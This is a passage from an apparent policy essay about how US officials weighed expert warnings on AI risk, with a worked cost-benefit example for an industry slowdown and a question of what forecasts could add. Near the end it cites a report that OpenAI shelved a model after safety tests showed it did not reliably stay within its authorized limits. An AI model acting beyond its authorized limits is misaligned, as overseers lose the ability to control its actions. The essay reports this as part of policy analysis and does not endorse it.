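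On one reading, the government received a clear warning from the people who knew the technology best and failed to act on most of it. If so, better forecasts would have made little difference, because the obstacles were competition with China, the money at stake and reluctance to regulate.

Officials may instead have understood the warning but weighed the costs and benefits differently. Two officials might agree that there is a 5 percent chance of an AI disaster costing $5 trillion, and that a slowdown would prevent it. One supports the slowdown because they think it would cost $100 billion, which makes it worthwhile if the risk is above 2 percent. The other opposes it because they expect it to hand the lead to a rival country and put the cost at $500 billion, which raises the threshold to 10 percent. The industry was also divided, with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implying that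 an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Officials could also have suspected that leading companies wanted rules that would burden their competitors.

The public record doesn't show which reading is right, and both may be true of different officials. The first implies that advocates should work on incentives and binding rules. The second gives epistemic tools a larger role, because officials who disagree about the downsides of a slowdown need forecasts of how it would affect the economy and how rivals would respond. The September warnings contained much more about the danger than about the economic effects or rivals' responses.

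Warnings sometimes change decisions, especially when their recipients have the authority to act. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. The company had the test results, controlled the release and had just suffered a damaging public scandal. The US government had less direct evidence and different interests. It moved from rejecting guardrails to endorsing external auditors in about two weeks, which may mean that the warnings had some effect, but nobody yet knows whether the auditors will have any power.
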